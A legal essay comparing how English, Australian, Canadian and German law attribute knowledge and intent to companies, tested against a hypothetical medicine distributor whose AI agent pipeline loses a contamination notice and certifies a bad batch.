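Mrs Justice Dias (2026) rejected this in *Veranova Bidco LP v Johnson Matthey PLC*. She held that at least one executive had to know the facts and also know, or be reckless about, what the company had promised and whether it was false. None of the four came close to meeting this test. She relied on a 2021 Court of Appeal decision about HSBC, which had held accounts for a bank that turned out to be a Ponzi scheme. The claimant said that HSBC's management had run HSBC in such a way that nobody realised what was going on, and Sir Geoffrey Vos answered that this was "negligence not dishonesty".

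The point may not be settled. Macfarlanes' *Corporate dishonesty* notes that the judge gave the buyer permission to appeal because there was no clear authority. It also contrasts the case with *Synthos v Ineos*, decided earlier in 2026, in which a judge combined several people's knowledge. The contract in *Synthos* stated that what certain individuals knew would count as the company's knowledge. Companies can therefore agree to a collective knowledge rule between themselves, but the patient in the medicine case has no such contract.

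### Section 250

Parliament has widened the range of people whose crimes count as a company's own. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 came into force on 29 June 2026. If a "senior manager" commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of his authority, the company or partnership also commits it.

A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing or organising the whole or a substantial part of an organisation's activities, or in deciding how that is done. Job titles do not determine who qualifies. Watson Farley & Williams' *Corporate Crime* (2026) suggests that heads of department and operational leads may. Clement probably would not, since one shop among several hundred is hardly a substantial part of Tesco's business, but the regional director above him might.

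According to an article on Mondaq, a legal information service, a manager acts within their authority if the act is of a type that they had general authority to do, or that someone in their position would ordinarily do. The manager need not have had permission to commit the crime. For example, a head of quality who signs a certificate she knows to be false acts within her authority, because signing certificates is her job.

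The new rule covers every criminal offence in the United Kingdom, with an exception for some conduct that takes place entirely abroad. Previously, section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 applied the same test only to economic crimes listed in a schedule, including theft, false accounting and conspiracy to defraud. The 2026 Act repeals both the section and the schedule.

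English prosecutors, unlike American ones, do not have to show that the manager meant to benefit the company, and good compliance procedures are no defence. The rule is severe as written, but Slaughter and May reported in May 2026 that prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version.

The section does not allow a court to combine what managers know. Suppose that the medicine distributor's quality director has read the notice about batch 114 but does not know that anyone is certifying the batch. Its sales director signs the certificate but has never heard of the notice. Both are senior managers acting within their authority, and together they know about both the notice and the certification. But a prosecutor must first show that one of them committed an offence. The quality director made no statement, and the sales director believed what she signed. Neither is guilty, so there is no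 offence for section 250 to attribute to the company. A US court, the Fourth Circuit, held Westinghouse liable in a civil case where knowledge was divided in almost the same way.

The result changes if the quality director learns of the certificate and lets it go out. One person, the director, then has the whole guilty mind, and she may be guilty of fraud, or of helping to commit it, even though someone else signed.

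### Management and procedures

Two groups of offences focus on the organisation rather than the individual. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 goes further. An organisation commits the offence if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. Senior management's part must have been a substantial element in the breach.

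No individual has to be guilty. The jury can consider several managers' decisions together, none of them criminal alone, and conclude that the organisation was very badly run. Adding together several people's carelessness is easier to justify than adding together what each of them innocently knew, because the statute doesn't require anyone to have been aware of anything. But the statute applies only when somebody dies.

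Under the "failure to prevent" offences, a company is liable if an "associated person", such as an employee or an agent working on its behalf, commits bribery or fraud or facilitates tax evasion. The company has a defence if it had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent the crime. The associated person can be quite junior, so the prosecutor does not need a directing mind or a senior manager. Because the defence depends on the company's procedures, some lawyers see English law moving towards judging companies by their systems. But even a company with terrible procedures is not liable under these offences unless an associated person commits the underlying crime.

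### The medicine batch in England

In version 1 the distributor runs all three AI agents, and no human has read the notice. A prosecution for knowingly making a false statement fails under the identification doctrine because no directing mind knew that the certificate was false. It also fails under section 250 because no senior manager knew. The orchestrator software might well organise a substantial part of the distributor's activities, but a senior manager has to be an "individual", which software is not. There is also no fraudster whom the distributor failed to stop.

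The 2007 Act could apply only if the patient died, and does not cover non-fatal injuries, however severe. The prosecution would ask who decided to release medicines based on a summary, whether anyone checked summaries against the original notices, and what managers did about earlier omissions. A single unforeseeable error would not be a gross breach, but running the pipeline for a year without checking any summaries against the notices might be, if senior managers had chosen to do so.

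In version 3 an employee saw an alert and ignored it, so the result depends on his job and why he ignored it. If he was a warehouse worker with no say over certificates, he knew of the danger but made no false statement, and he is too junior for section 250 to apply. If his job was to stop such certificates and he dishonestly let this one through to save a sale, he may have committed fraud. The distributor could then be liable for failing to prevent it, unless its procedures were reasonable.

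If the employee was the head of quality, section 250 could make a difference. She would probably not have been the distributor's directing mind under *Tesco* unless the board had given her full discretion, but she could well be a senior manager. Suppose she read the alert, understood that agent 3 was about to certify the batch, and let it do so. According to a 2005 judgment that Dias quotes, if the person who makes a false statement does not know that it is false, the court may have to consider those who "allowed it to be made". This supports looking at her state of mind, since the same reasoning should apply when software makes the statement. If she committed an offence, the distributor committed it too.

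If she dismissed the alert without opening it, the prosecutor would have to rely on wilful blindness, which English judges often call "blind-eye knowledge". Under the HSBC decision, she must have had a targeted suspicion and then decided not to ask. A head of quality who dismisses forty alerts every morning may have had no suspicion about batch 114.

### The manager who approved the pipeline

Some manager presumably authorised the three agents to issue certificates. If he knew nothing about batch 114, he will not usually have committed an offence that requires knowledge, because he knew that the pipeline would make statements to the regulator and the hospital but not that this one would be false. A prosecutor also cannot attribute to him the knowledge of the employee in version 3 who saw the alert. That would combine one person's conduct with another's guilty mind, which the judge rejected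 in *Veranova*.

The answer is less certain if the manager had been warned about the pipeline. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person who makes a false statement commits fraud if he knows that it is, or *might be*, untrue or misleading, acts dishonestly, and intends to make a gain or cause a loss. Suppose the manager had read a test report showing that agent 2 dropped one contamination notice in fifty, and still allowed agent 3 to certify, without qualification, that batches had no open notice. He would have known that any of those certificates might be untrue. A jury could find that dishonest, especially if he had hidden the report from the hospital.

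A manager who never commissioned the test is safer, at least from liability for fraud, which unfortunately gives him a reason not to look. Blind-eye knowledge removes some of this advantage, because a manager who suspects that agent 2 is dropping contamination notices, and cancels the test to avoid finding out, may be treated as knowing it. A general belief that AI makes mistakes is probably not specific enough to count as blind-eye knowledge. Devlin's fraudulent division also removes some of the advantage. A manager who deliberately keeps the notices from the certifying agent so that it will issue false certificates is using the software as his instrument and is himself dishonest.

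## How Australia and Canada judge the organisation as a whole

An English prosecutor who finds a badly run company but no guilty manager usually has to drop any offence that requires knowledge. Prosecutors in Australia and Canada have other options. Some Australian judges now read a company's intentions from the way it organises its work, and Australia's federal Criminal Code lets courts do much the same with "corporate culture". Both countries also let courts combine several people's conduct to prove negligence.

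### Reading a company's intentions from its systems

Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, developed systems intentionality, the theory that a company's systems, policies and practices show its state of mind. She designed it for companies whose knowledge is spread among many employees, or whose software does work that hardly anyone sees. Bant asks what kind of system the company was running, rather than adding up what its employees knew. In *Catching the corporate conscience*, she contrasts her theory with the American approach in *Bank of New England*.

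Bant starts from the premise that companies act through systems. A company has no memory or intuition of its own, so it needs procedures to stay consistent as its staff change. Its systems can include the board of directors, sales scripts, bonus schemes and payment programs. Bant looks at how a system works in practice, because the written version may be quite different. Her example is Crown, a casino operator with a "responsible gaming" policy. A royal commission found in 2021 that its real policy was closer to profit at any cost.

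The main objection to this premise is that somebody has to make a system the company's own. A shortcut invented by three people in a warehouse is a practice, but it hardly represents the mind of a company with ten thousand employees. If the prosecutor must show that senior managers approved the shortcut, then prosecutors must again find a guilty senior person. Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, admits that this part of the theory is underdeveloped. She answers that a company can adopt a practice tacitly, for instance by training new staff in it or paying bonuses for it. That is convincing for a ten-year-old habit, but much less so for a software setting that an engineer changed last month.

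The next premise is that a system has a purpose, which an outsider can infer from its design and operation. Bant compares a company to a cook following a recipe. An onlooker can see that she means to bake a cake without reading her mind, even if a food processor or a hired helper does the mixing. If she says she is baking cakes but keeps producing pancakes and starts charging for them, she means to make pancakes.

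Bant distinguishes intending to do something from intending to bring about a result. A company's system always shows that the company meant to do what the system does, but it shows that the company meant to bring about a particular result only if the system is apt to produce that result and always or usually does.

A system designed to harm people and one that is badly built can look the same from outside. Suppose two distributors use software that drops one safety notice in fifty. The first set it up that way because notices delay sales. The second bought cheap software and never tested it. Patients suffer the same injuries in both cases, but only the first distributor intended to lose the notices.

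Bant would use a system's history to distinguish mistaken outcomes from intended ones. A system that runs according to plan seldom does so by accident, so she would make the company prove that a harmful outcome was a mistake. The company could show that a step failed, as when a cook's normally reliable food processor breaks down. Correcting the problem promptly also suggests a mistake, while a company that lets the harm recur appears to accept it. She has in mind the Australian financial companies that blamed "systems errors" for long-running misconduct.

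This test works well when the company knew about the errors, because a court can then judge how it reacted, but a company that never looked for errors has no reaction to judge. Bant treats the absence of an audit as a design choice. Sometimes it is, but often nobody thought about doing an audit, and that is ordinarily just negligence. Requiring the company to prove a mistake also fits badly with criminal trials, where the prosecution normally has to prove guilt.

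Bant concludes from these premises that the system shows both what the company intends and what it knows. A company must know the features its system needs to work, since otherwise its success would depend on luck. Similarly, a cook who regularly bakes good cakes must know that the recipe calls for eggs.

This argument establishes that a company knows what makes its system work, but the company may still not know what makes it fail. The cook may know her recipe perfectly without knowing that today's eggs are bad. Similarly, the medicine distributor knows that its pipeline summarises notices and issues certificates, but it may not know about batch 114.

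Bant deals with failures mainly through recklessness. She argues that a company foresees a harm if it is an obvious risk of the company's system, or if it has happened repeatedly and the company has no process for responding. Repeated harm is fairly good evidence of foresight, at least if reports of it reached the company. An "obvious" risk is weaker evidence because it mostly shows what a reasonable company would have foreseen, so the D.C. Circuit's complaint about negligence by another name applies here too.

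Bant has also applied the theory to automated decisions, in a thought experiment about Robodebt. The Australian government introduced this debt-recovery scheme in 2016, and it pursued people who had received welfare payments. Ministers and senior officials later pleaded mistake and ignorance. In *Rethinking Public Responsibility*, Bant argues that the scheme itself suggested a culpable state of mind that went well beyond those individual failings.

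Automated systems suit the theory because their default settings record somebody's choices. Bant regards software as a tool with no autonomy. But an AI agent chooses many of its own steps, so its settings reveal less about what the operator wanted. A court would have to rely more on the instructions and permissions the operator gave the agent, the tests the operator ran, and what the operator did with the results.

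### The college that dropped its checks

Captain Cook College sold online vocational courses. Under a federal loan scheme, the government paid the fees directly to the college, and the student owed the government the fees plus 20%. The debt arose immediately after a "census date" in each unit of study. Outside recruiters signed up students, sometimes with gifts such as free laptops, and the college knew some recruiters misbehaved.

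The college had two safeguards against enrolling people who did not understand the loan or could not do the course. According to the law firm Lavan, staff phoned students about 48 hours after enrolment to check that they understood what they had signed. The college also monitored students in the first weeks and withdrew anyone it could not contact before the census date. These checks were effective. About half the students withdrew in time, so the college received no fees for them and the recruiters earned no commission.

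The recruiters complained, and the college dropped both safeguards. Between 7 September and 18 December 2015 it processed the enrolments of about 5,500 students, who came to owe more than $60 million. Lavan reports that 98% of them did not complete a single component of their course. The college's profits rose from $326,000 to $18.9 million, according to Melbourne Law School's *Corporate wrongdoers more likely to face justice*.

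The consumer regulator sued under section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law, which forbids "unconscionable" conduct in trade. *High Court on unconscionable conduct*, by the law firm JWS, explains that the test is whether the conduct was so far outside society's norms of acceptable commercial behaviour as to offend conscience. The regulator won at trial and largely won again on appeal. The High Court of Australia dismissed the college's final appeal in August 2024, in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024).

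Justice Gordon cited Bant's work and adopted its central idea. "Corporations 'think' and act through systems", she wrote, and "systems are inherently purposive". The college knew that recruiters might enrol unsuitable people, because it had created the safeguards to prevent this. By removing them, it showed that it intended to profit at the students' expense.

Justice Edelman reached a similar result in separate reasons, using an approach he called "systems liability". He accepted that the college may not have wanted unsuitable students for their own sake. But he reasoned that it had chosen to enrol them to increase its profits, and that a person who chooses the means to an end also intends the means. Both judges found that the college had acted knowingly and intentionally. On their approach, the regulator did not need to identify an individual whose state of mind would count as the college's.

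Edelman and Gordon differed over which systems belong to a company. Edelman described a system "built with the authority of senior persons controlling the company", while Gordon accepted that a system may also develop "organically as a practice". This difference could decide a case about AI agents. If engineers habitually switched off a slow safety check and never told their managers, Gordon's wording would probably cover the habit, but Edelman's might not. Bant prefers the wider version because executives could otherwise escape responsibility by staying ignorant.

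It is less clear how many of the seven judges support the theory. Two others, Steward and Beech-Jones, agreed with parts of Gordon's reasons. Bant listed them as supporters in 2024, but a year later called it only "arguable" that they had endorsed the relevant analysis. If they are counted, a majority of four judges accepted some form of systems reasoning, rather than two.

The court's official summary, *Wills v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission & Ors* (2024), bases the decision on the removal of two controls that had reduced known risks. It contains no general rule about companies' states of mind, so the court as a whole did not settle whether a prosecutor in a criminal trial, or a claimant in a deceit case, can use a company's systems to prove knowledge or intention. The court also left open whose approval makes a system the company's own, and whether the company must prove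 a mistake.

The case was also not a hard test of the theory. Blake Wills was chief operating officer of the college's parent company and, for some of the period, acting head of the college. The court held that he knew the essential facts and took part in the wrongdoing, so at least one senior person understood what was going on. The evidence was also unusually clear, because a court could compare the college's system before and after the change. Most badly built systems have been bad from the beginning, so they allow no such comparison.

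An earlier case, against the training company Empower, is closer to the problem of scattered knowledge. The regulator did not allege that any officer of Empower knew of any particular recruiter's misconduct, and it had no sales scripts or training manuals to prove that Empower approved of the misconduct. The judge looked at how Empower had arranged its recruitment. The company sent out practically untrained recruiters on commission, helped to pay for the laptops, and had no process for making sure that recruiters obeyed consumer law. She found that this system showed "callous indifference" to consumer protection. That finding supports Bant, but it concerned a general attitude towards customers and would not have shown whether Empower knew that a particular statement to a particular student was false.

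### An unstated turn in England

Cheong, in *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*, argues that English courts have begun to reason in much the same way without acknowledging it. He cites *Chandler*, *Vedanta* and *Okpabi*, which concern whether a parent company owes a duty of care to people harmed by its subsidiary's business. He sees *Productivity Partners* as providing the vocabulary for a change already under way, and argues that this change is compatible with ordinary negligence law and with treating each company as a separate legal person.

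Cheong is probably right that judges in these cases paid attention to how a corporate group actually ran its business. But these are negligence cases, which do not require proof of knowledge, and in *Vedanta* and *Okpabi* the Supreme Court decided only that the claims were arguable enough to go ahead. When knowledge was at issue in *Veranova* in 2026, the judge still required one executive to have known all the relevant facts. If English courts are starting to judge companies by their systems, they are not yet doing so for the offences and claims where prosecutors and victims most need it.

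### Australia's Criminal Code

Australia's legislators adopted a version of the idea long before its judges did. Part 2.5 of the Criminal Code, which applies to federal offences, has one rule for intention, knowledge and recklessness and another for negligence.

Under section 12.3, a company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it "expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted" the offence. The prosecutor can prove this by showing that the board or a senior manager was involved, that the company had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance", or that it failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. Corporate culture means "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company or the relevant part of it.

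The provision on failing to maintain a culture of compliance is very wide. It would easily cover a sales team whose managers laugh at the compliance manual. It could also make a company's neglect of its own standards proof of knowledge, although neglect is normally a sign of negligence.

Prosecutors have made little use of the section. Bant writes that it has largely failed as a way of holding companies liable after the event, because it is unclear what evidence proves a culture and hard to infer from a general culture the specific knowledge or intention that an offence requires. A company may be careless about safety in general without knowing that a particular certificate is false. The Law Commission of England and Wales rejected corporate culture as an option for reform in 2022. In Australia, the concept has had more influence on compliance programmes and decisions about who may hold a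 casino licence than on prosecutions.

Section 12.4 deals with negligence and is easier to apply. Even if no individual was negligent enough to be guilty, the company may be negligent when its conduct is "viewed as a whole", which the court does by "aggregating the conduct of any number of its employees, agents or officers". The section names two kinds of evidence: inadequate management, control or supervision, and failure to provide "adequate systems for conveying relevant information to relevant persons" in the company.

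The second kind of evidence fits the medicine case almost exactly. If a company badly failed to provide a decent way of getting information to the people who needed it, the Code treats that failure as a form of negligence. It does not treat the company as knowing everything its staff knew. Devlin's objection to combining innocent minds does not apply, because the prosecutor is not trying to prove dishonesty. The negligence must still meet the Code's strict criminal test.

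Many other Australian statutes treat the acts and states of mind of a company's officers, employees and agents as the company's own. As Bant notes, a court can use them to combine one person's act with another's state of mind, which the judge in *Veranova* refused to do. But one person must still have the whole required state of mind, so the statutes do not help when several people each know only part of the truth.

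### Canada's Criminal Code

Canada changed its law in 2004, after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners in 1992. Under section 22.1 of the Criminal Code, an organisation can be guilty of an offence of negligence if "two or more of its representatives" act, or fail to act, in a way that would have made one person guilty if that person had done all of it. The prosecutor must also show that the responsible senior officer, or the senior officers "collectively", departed "markedly" from the care one could reasonably expect to prevent the offence.

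For example, one factory employee removes the guard from a machine for cleaning, and another switches the machine on, assuming the guard is back in place. A Canadian court can treat the two acts as if one person had done both. The company is guilty only if its senior officers' precautions were also markedly inadequate, so a single mix-up between employees is not enough. Australia's section 12.4 has no equivalent second step, although poor management is one way of proving the negligence.

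Section 22.2 covers offences that require knowledge, intention or another kind of fault beyond negligence, and it doesn't allow the same combination. The organisation is liable only if a senior officer, intending at least partly to benefit it, commits the offence, directs others' work so that they carry it out, or knows that a representative is committing it and fails to take all reasonable steps to stop it. Two directors who each know half the facts do not satisfy the section, which makes Canadian law close to English law on this point.

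Section 2 defines "representative" as "a director, partner, employee, member, agent or contractor of the organization". A vendor that runs one of the AI agents for the distributor under a service contract could be the distributor's representative. A company that only licenses software to the distributor is less certain to count as its contractor. The Australian list is shorter, and a contractor counts under section 12.4 only if it is also the company's agent.

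In both codes, "agent" means a person or company that acts for another, so an AI agent does not qualify, however much of the work it does. A court that wants to combine conduct in a pipeline has to find the people and companies that chose, configured and supervised the software.

### What the pipeline's design could show

In version 1 of the medicine case, where no human read the dropped notice, an investigator using Bant's theory would ask how the distributor came to have a pipeline that could lose it.

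The most damaging evidence against the distributor would be that it had once compared every certificate with the original notices and stopped because the comparison delayed shipments. That would closely resemble the college's conduct. Instructions to agent 2 to leave out anything likely to block a sale would be almost as damaging. If nobody had ever built such a comparison, the investigator would look for earlier failures. If an error log listed ten dropped notices and the distributor hadn't changed the pipeline after any of them, that would suggest it had accepted the risk. A bonus for staff who released batches quickly would also suggest this.

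Other evidence would help the distributor. If agent 2 had kept every notice in a thousand test runs, and the distributor had repaired it within a day of learning about the patient, Bant would probably call the failure a genuine systems error. A pipeline that repeatedly compresses its handoffs is a harder case. An operator who had read Sun and colleagues' results on lost warnings and compressed the handoffs anyway would have foreseen the risk. If the operator had never heard of those results, the design alone may prove only carelessness.

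Even the worst discovery may not be enough if the offence is giving information "knowing" that it is false. The college's system was evidence of what it was willing to do to students in general, but the distributor's prosecutor has to prove knowledge about one certificate. She could argue that a company that deliberately removes the only check on its certificates intends some of them to be false, and so should count as knowing that this one was. A court might accept this if the distributor used false certificates to increase sales. If the distributor had only tolerated a risk of error, it would be better described as reckless, and could not be convicted of an offence that requires knowledge.

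The Code attributes to a company the acts of its employees, agents and officers, but agent 3, the software that issued the certificate, is none of these. A prosecutor relying on section 12.3 would therefore also have to persuade the court that the distributor itself made the statement using its software, or that the employee who set agent 3 to work did so. Treating agent 3 as a tool in this way seems sensible, but Part 2.5 contains no rule for software.

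Negligence is a more promising charge in version 1. Suppose one employee chose agent 2 without testing it, a second gave agent 3 permission to certify batches by itself, and a third stopped reading the error reports. Perhaps none of them was careless enough to deserve punishment. Under section 12.4, an Australian court could consider the three employees' conduct together, if a federal offence of negligence covered the harm. It could also ask why the notice never reached a "relevant person", since passing information between AI agents does not deliver it to any person.

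A Canadian court could combine the same three employees' conduct on a charge of criminal negligence causing bodily harm. Unlike the English corporate manslaughter statute, this charge does not require the patient's death. The prosecutor would still have to show that the senior officer responsible for the pipeline had fallen markedly short of the expected standard of care, perhaps by letting it issue certificates for months without asking whether anyone checked them.

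In version 4 the certificate is true, and the patient is harmed because two approved substitutions are dangerous together. The pipeline's design shows an intention to keep supplying medicines during a shortage, which is respectable. On Bant's theory, the distributor also knows that two agents choose substitutes separately and that no step checks the combination. That does not mean it knows that these two substances injure people when combined. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need further evidence, such as reports of earlier reactions or a decision to remove a pharmacist who used to review the combinations.

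Without such evidence, the prosecutor can only argue negligence. Each person who approved a substitution may have acted sensibly, while the company as a whole failed to assign anyone to review both. If the danger appears in a standard pharmacy reference, a court could well find that failure serious. If no pharmacist could have known of it, combining everyone's conduct makes no difference, because nobody's conduct fell below the required standard.

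## Germany's duty to organise knowledge and where it stops

Under Australia's Criminal Code, a company that badly fails to pass information to the people who need it may be negligent. German civil courts can go further. Under a duty to organise knowledge, they can treat a company as knowing what a properly organised company would have recorded and passed on. Judges developed this duty for contracts and have refused to use it to prove that a company harmed someone deliberately.

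### From the officer to the files

In 1956 and 1964, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), held that an organisation knew a fact if any one of the officers who jointly represented it knew that fact. The court inferred this from rules that let a person give a company notice by telling a single board member. It recounted this history in *Auslegung der Marktmissbrauchsrichtlinie* (2025), an order about the diesel emissions scandal.

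In the slaughterhouse case of 1989, a municipality had sold a defective slaughterhouse, and the official who knew about the defect took no part in the sale. The court treated the municipality as knowing about the defect. A private seller would have remembered it, and a buyer should not be worse off because the seller is an organisation whose officials come and go. An organisation can keep files to preserve what its officials know.

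In the contaminated-land case of 1996, the parties disputed whether a company had known about the contamination when it sold the land. By then the court was relying less on the rank of the person who knew and more on how the company should have organised its internal communication. The rule also covered employees below the top level whose job was to handle certain matters on their own responsibility, take note of the information involved and pass it on where necessary. German lawyers call such an employee a *Wissensvertreter*, or knowledge representative.

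The 1996 judgment leads to a three-step test. A court first asks whether the fact was worth recording. This depends on how likely the fact was to matter later, judged from the position of the employee at the time they learned it. A supplier's warning about a contaminated batch is worth recording, but the colour of the supplier's van is not, even if it later turns out to be important.

The court then considers whether a well-organised company would have passed the fact on. If the people who know something can see that it matters to colleagues, the company has to make sure it reaches them.

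Finally, the person acting for the company must have had a reason to look the fact up and been able to do so with reasonable effort. Someone selling a plot of land has reason to read the file on that plot, but not forty years of letters about neighbouring plots.

If the answer is yes at each step, the company counts as knowing the fact even if nobody involved in the transaction knew it. American courts that combine employees' knowledge do not require these steps.

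The obvious objection, familiar from the American cases, is that this treats carelessness as knowledge. The Bundesgerichtshof, following the legal scholar Grigoleit and others, accepts that attribution must preserve the difference between the two. But it adds that a company cannot literally know anything, so a court always has to decide what to treat as the company's knowledge. This explains why courts need some rule, but not why the rule should resemble negligence so closely. A better justification, from the slaughterhouse case, is that the other party to a contract should not lose out because of how the company divides its work.

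That justification also limits the rule. Courts apply it to contracts, and they have extended it to tax and to the recovery of payments made before an insolvency. But when an organisation is the victim of a wrong and its time limit for suing depends on when it learned of its claim, courts count only what was known to the person it had put in charge of the matter. The judges who hear most injury cases have never decided whether the rule can apply to liability for wrongs in general, but they have ruled it out for one important kind.

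### The carmaker and the engine supplier

Under section 826 of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way that offends good morals must compensate them. Many drivers relied on this section after the diesel scandal. One of them had bought a used Audi A6 for €26,890 in May 2015. Volkswagen, Audi's parent company, had developed the engine and supplied it to Audi. The engine's software detected when the car was on a test stand and kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the legal limits there, but not on the road.

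An appeal court in Naumburg ordered Audi to pay the driver about €20,000. It assumed that senior people at Volkswagen had decided to use the software, and attributed their intention to Audi. The Bundesgerichtshof overturned this decision on 8 March 2021 (*VI ZR 505/19*). A company is liable under section 826 only if one of its own senior representatives has personally met every element of the wrong, including the mental ones. Combining knowledge cannot justify the moral condemnation that the section requires. A court may not construct a deliberate deception "mosaic-like" from what different people in a company knew, and it certainly may not do so across two separate companies. Devlin reasoned in much the same way in the English bungalow case.

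The judges sent the case against Audi back so that the driver could add to his evidence. They said Audi would be liable if its own representatives had known that the engines contained the software and had installed them anyway. The installation alone did not prove that they knew.

The driver also had trouble getting the evidence. In a 2020 case against Volkswagen, the court had required the company to explain who had approved the software, because a decision so risky for the whole group would not normally be made without the board. Audi would have had to give a similar explanation only if the driver had pointed to some sign that its managers knew, such as evidence that Audi's staff had helped to develop the software, discussed the emissions limits with Volkswagen or tested the engine controls.

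Another Audi driver won his case in November 2021, although the court applied the same rule. The Bundesgerichtshof's judgment, *Haftung des Herstellers eines mit einer unzulässigen Abschalteinrichtung ausgestatteten Fahrzeugs* (2021), describes an arrangement much like the use of a vendor's AI agent. From 2008, Audi's automated production lines downloaded the engine software from Volkswagen's server. Volkswagen had locked the software, so Audi's employees could not change it. Volkswagen also handled the official approval of the cars on Audi's behalf.

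An appeal court in Munich had criticised Audi for leaving the approval entirely to Volkswagen. The Bundesgerichtshof held that this was not a reason to attribute Volkswagen's knowledge to Audi. German law does require companies to put a senior representative in charge of certain important tasks, and if a company fails to do so, a court treats whoever did the task as such a representative. But the judges saw no reason why getting a car approved had to be one of those tasks. Nor had anyone found that the Volkswagen employees who handled the approval knew about the software. The Munich court had also said that Audi should have checked the engine or asked Volkswagen how it met the limits. The Bundesgerichtshof replied that failing to do so could amount only to negligence, and section 826 requires intention.

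Audi lost because the Munich court had also found that at least one of the company's representatives actually knew. The court reasoned that the engine is the heart of a car, that Audi built diesel engines itself, and that everyone in the industry knew how hard it was to meet the emissions limits cheaply. It did not believe that Audi had installed the engine "blind". The Bundesgerichtshof accepted this finding because Audi had shown no legal error in it, and the driver kept his award of about €18,000.

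The requirement of one guilty person is less strict than it sounds, because the Munich court did not have to identify that person. It inferred from the importance of the decision and Audi's own expertise that somebody must have known.

An operator that builds a vendor's agent into its pipeline is in a position similar to Audi's. It uses software that it did not write and perhaps cannot inspect, and that the vendor can change from its own server. The operator may also rely on the vendor's word that the agent complies with the law. If courts won't attribute a parent company's knowledge to its subsidiary under section 826, they are even less likely to attribute an unrelated vendor's knowledge to a customer.

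A court would find it harder to infer knowledge in a case about an AI agent than in Audi's case. Engineers had designed Volkswagen's software to cheat, so some people knew about the cheating and Audi's managers could have learned of it. An agent that sometimes fails to pass on a warning may have a fault that nobody designed or noticed. A court could more easily infer that the operator knew of the fault if the operator had built similar agents itself and knew from experience that they lost information.

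### Knowledge attributed twice

A related lawsuit concerns Porsche SE, a holding company that had 32 employees in 2015, not counting its board, and owned 31.5% of Volkswagen's capital. Two members of its management board also sat on Volkswagen's. When the scandal became public in September 2015, the share prices of both companies collapsed. Investors led by a British pension fund sued Porsche SE, arguing that it should have warned the stock market earlier. The law required a listed company to publish, as soon as possible, price-sensitive information that directly concerned it.

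On 18 November 2025 the Bundesgerichtshof suspended the case and referred several questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, because the German disclosure rules implement an EU directive. The Bundesgerichtshof also explained how it would answer the questions under German law.

If the two men knew about the manipulation, the German judges would in principle treat their knowledge as Porsche SE's own. One informed board member is enough, even if he learned the fact in his other job. His duty to keep Volkswagen's secrets complicates this but does not necessarily protect Porsche SE. He could have asked Volkswagen's full board to decide whether to release the information, and failing to ask may itself have breached the duty to organise knowledge.

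The problem of "chain attribution" arises if neither man knew. If some engineers at Volkswagen knew about the software, and a well-organised company would have told its board, Volkswagen may count as knowing even though its board did not. The investors want to attribute this knowledge a second time, from Volkswagen to Porsche SE.

The judges provisionally conclude that a parent's duty to organise knowledge reaches only as far as the control it actually exercises over the subsidiary and the access to information that control gives it. The disclosure rules do not require the parent to take more control. Even if Porsche SE had failed to set up proper risk controls for the whole group, that alone would not be enough to attribute Volkswagen's knowledge to it. The judges allow one exception, where a parent has handed all or part of its own disclosure duty to the subsidiary, which Porsche SE had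 not done.

This seems right, because each attribution replaces what a person knew with what a company should have found out. After two attributions, a court could hold that Porsche SE knew something nobody there could have discovered.

The order is more favourable to investors on attribution within a single company. The judges saw no reason to apply the limits from the section 826 cases, because a failure to publish information does not carry the same moral condemnation. They leaned towards the view that the duty to disclose does not depend on knowledge, and that it could be enough that the information would have reached the responsible people in a reasonably organised company. A 2024 amendment to the EU rules may support requiring knowledge, since under its preamble a company should disclose certain sudden events once it learns of them.

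The EU court could still require chain attribution, at least for disclosure. In *Porsche Securities Litigation*, Deminor, a litigation funder that is paid only when investors recover money, treats the ruling as pending. That article appeared after the order was published on 28 January 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December. Deminor expects the case will probably return to the Stuttgart court after the ruling for more evidence.

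### German arguments about AI

The German debate about AI starts from section 166 of the Civil Code, under which a representative's knowledge counts as that of the person represented. In 2018 the legal theorist Gunther Teubner proposed giving autonomous software a limited legal capacity, so that it could act as its user's representative. If legislators or judges accepted this, section 166 could apply to whatever information the software held. Agent 1 in the medicine case receives, records and passes on notices, which is much of what a knowledge representative does, but German law does not recognise it as a representative.

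Under the duty to organise knowledge, a court may not need to decide whether software knows anything, because it can examine how the company handled its information. The Porsche SE order contains support for and against this view. In one passage, the Bundesgerichtshof refers to information within a company's sphere of control, which would easily include a database. In another, it makes the duty to pass information on depend on whether "those who actually know" can see that it matters to others, which assumes that a human has read it.

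AI also adds urgency to Grigoleit's concern about erasing the line between knowledge and carelessness. An agent can search millions of records in seconds, so a court could say that looking up almost any fact takes only reasonable effort. A company would then count as knowing nearly everything it stores, unless the other two steps limited this more strictly, especially the question of whether anyone could have seen at the time that the fact would matter.

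### The medicine batch in Germany

In version 1, where no human has read the notice, the test's three steps are easy to apply. A contamination notice is worth recording, and agent 1 did record it. A well-organised distributor would have passed it to whoever certifies the batch. Whoever certifies that a batch has no open notice has a very good reason to look for one. If the court accepts that the test can apply to a notice read only by software, the distributor counts as knowing that batch 114 was contaminated.

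This would help the hospital, which bought the medicine, if the sales contract excluded liability for defects. A German seller cannot rely on such a clause if it fraudulently concealed the defect, and under the slaughterhouse and contaminated-land cases, a buyer can use attributed knowledge to prove this. Fraudulent concealment in a contract claim therefore requires less than intentional harm under section 826.

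The patient has no contract with the distributor. However badly the distributor organised its records, her claim under section 826 fails because no senior representative knew about the notice. She would need evidence that, for example, a director knew agent 2 was dropping contamination notices, accepted that some certificates would be false and let the pipeline continue. Otherwise she has to rely on negligence or product liability.

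In version 2, only vendor X holds the warning. The distributor cannot see X's records, so under the reasoning in the Porsche SE order, it does not count as knowing of the warning. The result might change if the distributor's contract gave it a right to inspect those records.

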